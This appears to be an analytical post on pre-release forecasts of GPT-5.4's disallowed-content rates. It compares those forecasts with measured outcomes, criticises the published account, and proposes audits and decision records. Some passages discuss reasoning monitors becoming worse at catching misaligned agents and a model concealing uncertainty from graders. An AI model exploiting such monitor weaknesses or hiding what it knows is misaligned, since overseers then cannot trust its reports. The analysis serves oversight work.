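Williams and colleagues describe the 6 March filing as preceding the release, but OpenAI's launch announcement and Fortune (2026) date the start of the rollout to Thursday 5 March. The counting period also implies a release on 5 March, since it covered days 7 to 21 after release and ran from 12 to 26 March. The gradual rollout may explain the difference. A registry entry is supposed to settle whether a filing came before the release, but the discrepancy hardly affects this test because the counting period had not begun by 6 March.

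### What OpenAI knew at release

Only forecasts made by early March could have informed the release decision, so those are the ones to score when judging that decision. The April forecasts are better evidence of what the improved method can do.

In its system card of 5 March, OpenAI published forecasts for 11 kinds of disallowed content. The table compares these forecasts, which may differ slightly from those OpenAI filed the next day, with the later figures from Williams and colleagues. All rates are per 100,000 turns, and those from the card are converted from percentages.

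| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate in card | Forecast in card | GPT-5.2 rate in paper | April forecast | GPT-5.4 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 55.9 | 46.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 59.5 | 47.1 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 16.2 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
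| Hate | 27.1 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Mental health | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.6 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 | 22.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 10.8 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

OpenAI's card predicted falls for 8 of the 11 behaviours, but by the paper's figures 8 of the 11 rose. When each forecast is compared with the old rate from the same document, the card's forecasts got the direction right for 4 behaviours and the April forecasts for 7. OpenAI also expected the real rates to be lower than the card's forecasts, because other safeguards would stop some bad replies, but 10 of the 11 were higher.

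Some of this may come from changes in measurement. Even for GPT-5.2, the two documents give different rates for sexual content, 59.5 in one and 88.7 in the other. Comparing the card's forecast with the paper's outcome would therefore measure more than forecasting error.

OpenAI concluded in the card that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in bad behaviour. It did not define the phrase, so nobody can say whether the rise in emotional reliance from 12.6 to 32.1 counts against the prediction.

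In the same card, OpenAI reported on 5 March that monitors reading GPT-5.4's reasoning had become much better at detecting misbehaviour in tests of misaligned agents. It also revised this section on 24 April after changing its method, and now reports a substantial decline on those tests. The new version has a date but does not mention that the earlier finding was the opposite. OpenAI thinks much of the decline reflects a flaw in the tests, and it plans to leave two of them out of future cards until it has improved them. That may be justified, but those two tests showed the largest declines, so the public record will lack the results readers most need.

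### How OpenAI described the study

On its web page about the study, OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. Both versions were, but many readers will assume that OpenAI fixed the published forecasts before release. The page omits the April revision, the corrections and the overall result against the old rate. It emphasises the large changes, where the simulation did best.

Williams and colleagues are more careful. They call the forecasts "outcome-blinded", but say that a later change to the simulation affected them and that the results do not support their main hypothesis. They also published the scores for all three versions, which show that the March forecasts did not beat the old rate either. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from the web page alone.

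The favourable figures received more coverage. The Decoder reported that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time, but that figure covers only the 13 large changes in disallowed content. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was correct 74% of the time.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

Outsiders can make their own forecasts by replaying public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat set. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

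A public replay could expose a very misleading forecast but not a slightly optimistic one. In a related analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. As an invented example, if a company forecast 20 incidents per 100,000 turns and an outsider's replay gave 45, the difference would be unremarkable. If the replay gave 400, the company should have to explain the gap.

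Publishing the old model's measured rates might help outsiders more. Used as forecasts for GPT-5.4, those rates were typically off by about 1.8× across the 20 behaviours (a calculated geometric mean). The comparison is rough because the WildChat figure averages three models. Still, an outsider who knew the old rates would probably do better to start from them and use WildChat to look for signs of change.

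Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning, either. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the grader raised the average error only slightly but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. An auditor who can read only the final replies should therefore not certify that a model is honest about what it knows.

The choice of grader matters too. When Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to grade 15 models from four companies, they warned that it might favour OpenAI's models. A second grader produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. It is more reassuring that the ranking closely matched one from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic, for the 11 models in both.

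The outcomes are still not independent, because OpenAI ran the WildChat study itself and only OpenAI can count what happens in its private conversations. An outside auditor could check those counts by re-grading a sample of flagged replies and secretly adding some known bad replies to see how many the grader flags.

The auditor could also control access to the outcomes. In the GPT-5.4 study, the counting period ended 25 days before the team filed its revised forecasts. Outsiders have only the team's word that nobody looked at the results in those 25 days. The team also doesn't claim that it knew nothing about the released model, which people had been using and discussing for weeks.

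### Testing developers on their predictions

Besides checking a developer's forecast, a regulator could test how well the developer predicts its model's behaviour. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes giving a developer the results of some tests and asking it to predict the results of others. In his example, a regulator writes the new tests and describes them to the developer, which has to predict, without running the model, whether it will succeed at each one. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could require more testing, order closer monitoring or block the release.

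Beating chance is a poor standard if most answers are the same, because a developer could do it by always giving the common answer. Chan suggests instead comparing the developer with people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size. This is close to asking whether a forecast beats the base rate. The regulator would also need plenty of questions, because someone guessing on 20 questions, each with two equally likely answers, has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right.

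Chan notes that underestimating a danger may be worse than overestimating it, but that punishing only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate. He suggests also judging developers' reasoning, or penalising those who consistently overestimate. A simpler approach would be for the regulator to ask for probabilities and score them with a proper scoring rule. It could then allow for the greater harm from underestimates when it sets the threshold for release.

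A regulator might learn more by running the extra tests than by scoring developers' predictions of the results, and developers may all predict so badly that their scores do not distinguish between them. Predicting test results is also different from predicting real use. OpenAI's results on hard extremism prompts did not change at any release, so a developer could have predicted them perfectly and still failed to predict the rise among users.

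Chan's example assumes a licensing system that does not exist. If lawmakers required developers to estimate risks before release, they would also need to make developers report the outcomes, counted the same way as in the estimates. Otherwise a developer could meet its legal duty with forecasts that nobody could check.

### A record for each decision

A developer can make its decisions much easier to check by keeping a short record of each one. The example below uses OpenAI's rates for lying about tools. The people, the decision and the costs, which come from the earlier release case, are invented. The example also treats the April forecast as if it had been available at release.

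| Entry | Example | When to complete it |
|---|---|---|
| What to count | Lying about tools, using a frozen grader, from 7 to 21 days after release | Before forecasting |
| Costs, and who set them | $2 per incident and $800,000 for the delay, set by a risk team that does not report to the head of product | Before forecasting |
| Threshold | 167 per 100,000 turns | Before forecasting |
| Who may override it | The chief executive, who must give written reasons to the board | Before forecasting |
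| Base rate | 65.0, from GPT-5.2 | Before deciding |
| Forecast | 198.2, with its range and the version of the simulation | Before deciding |
| Decision | The risk team advised fixing the fault first, but the chief executive chose to release | On the day |
| Revisions | Each new figure with its date and reason, keeping the old one | When they occur |
| Outcome | 206.8, so releasing cost about $193,000 more than fixing first | After the counting period |

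The developer should score overrides the same way it scores forecasts. If executives override the threshold ten times, always in favour of release, and eight of those decisions turn out worse than following it would have, the company has a reason to restrict their power to override.

For an incident, the team can record the alert's base rate, the team's own estimate and the threshold in a few minutes, then add the outcome later. The records should include false alarms as well as real incidents.

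Some entries may be too sensitive to publish, such as details of an unfixed security flaw. The developer can still give an outside auditor a dated copy before release, so that the auditor can later confirm which numbers the developer had when it decided.
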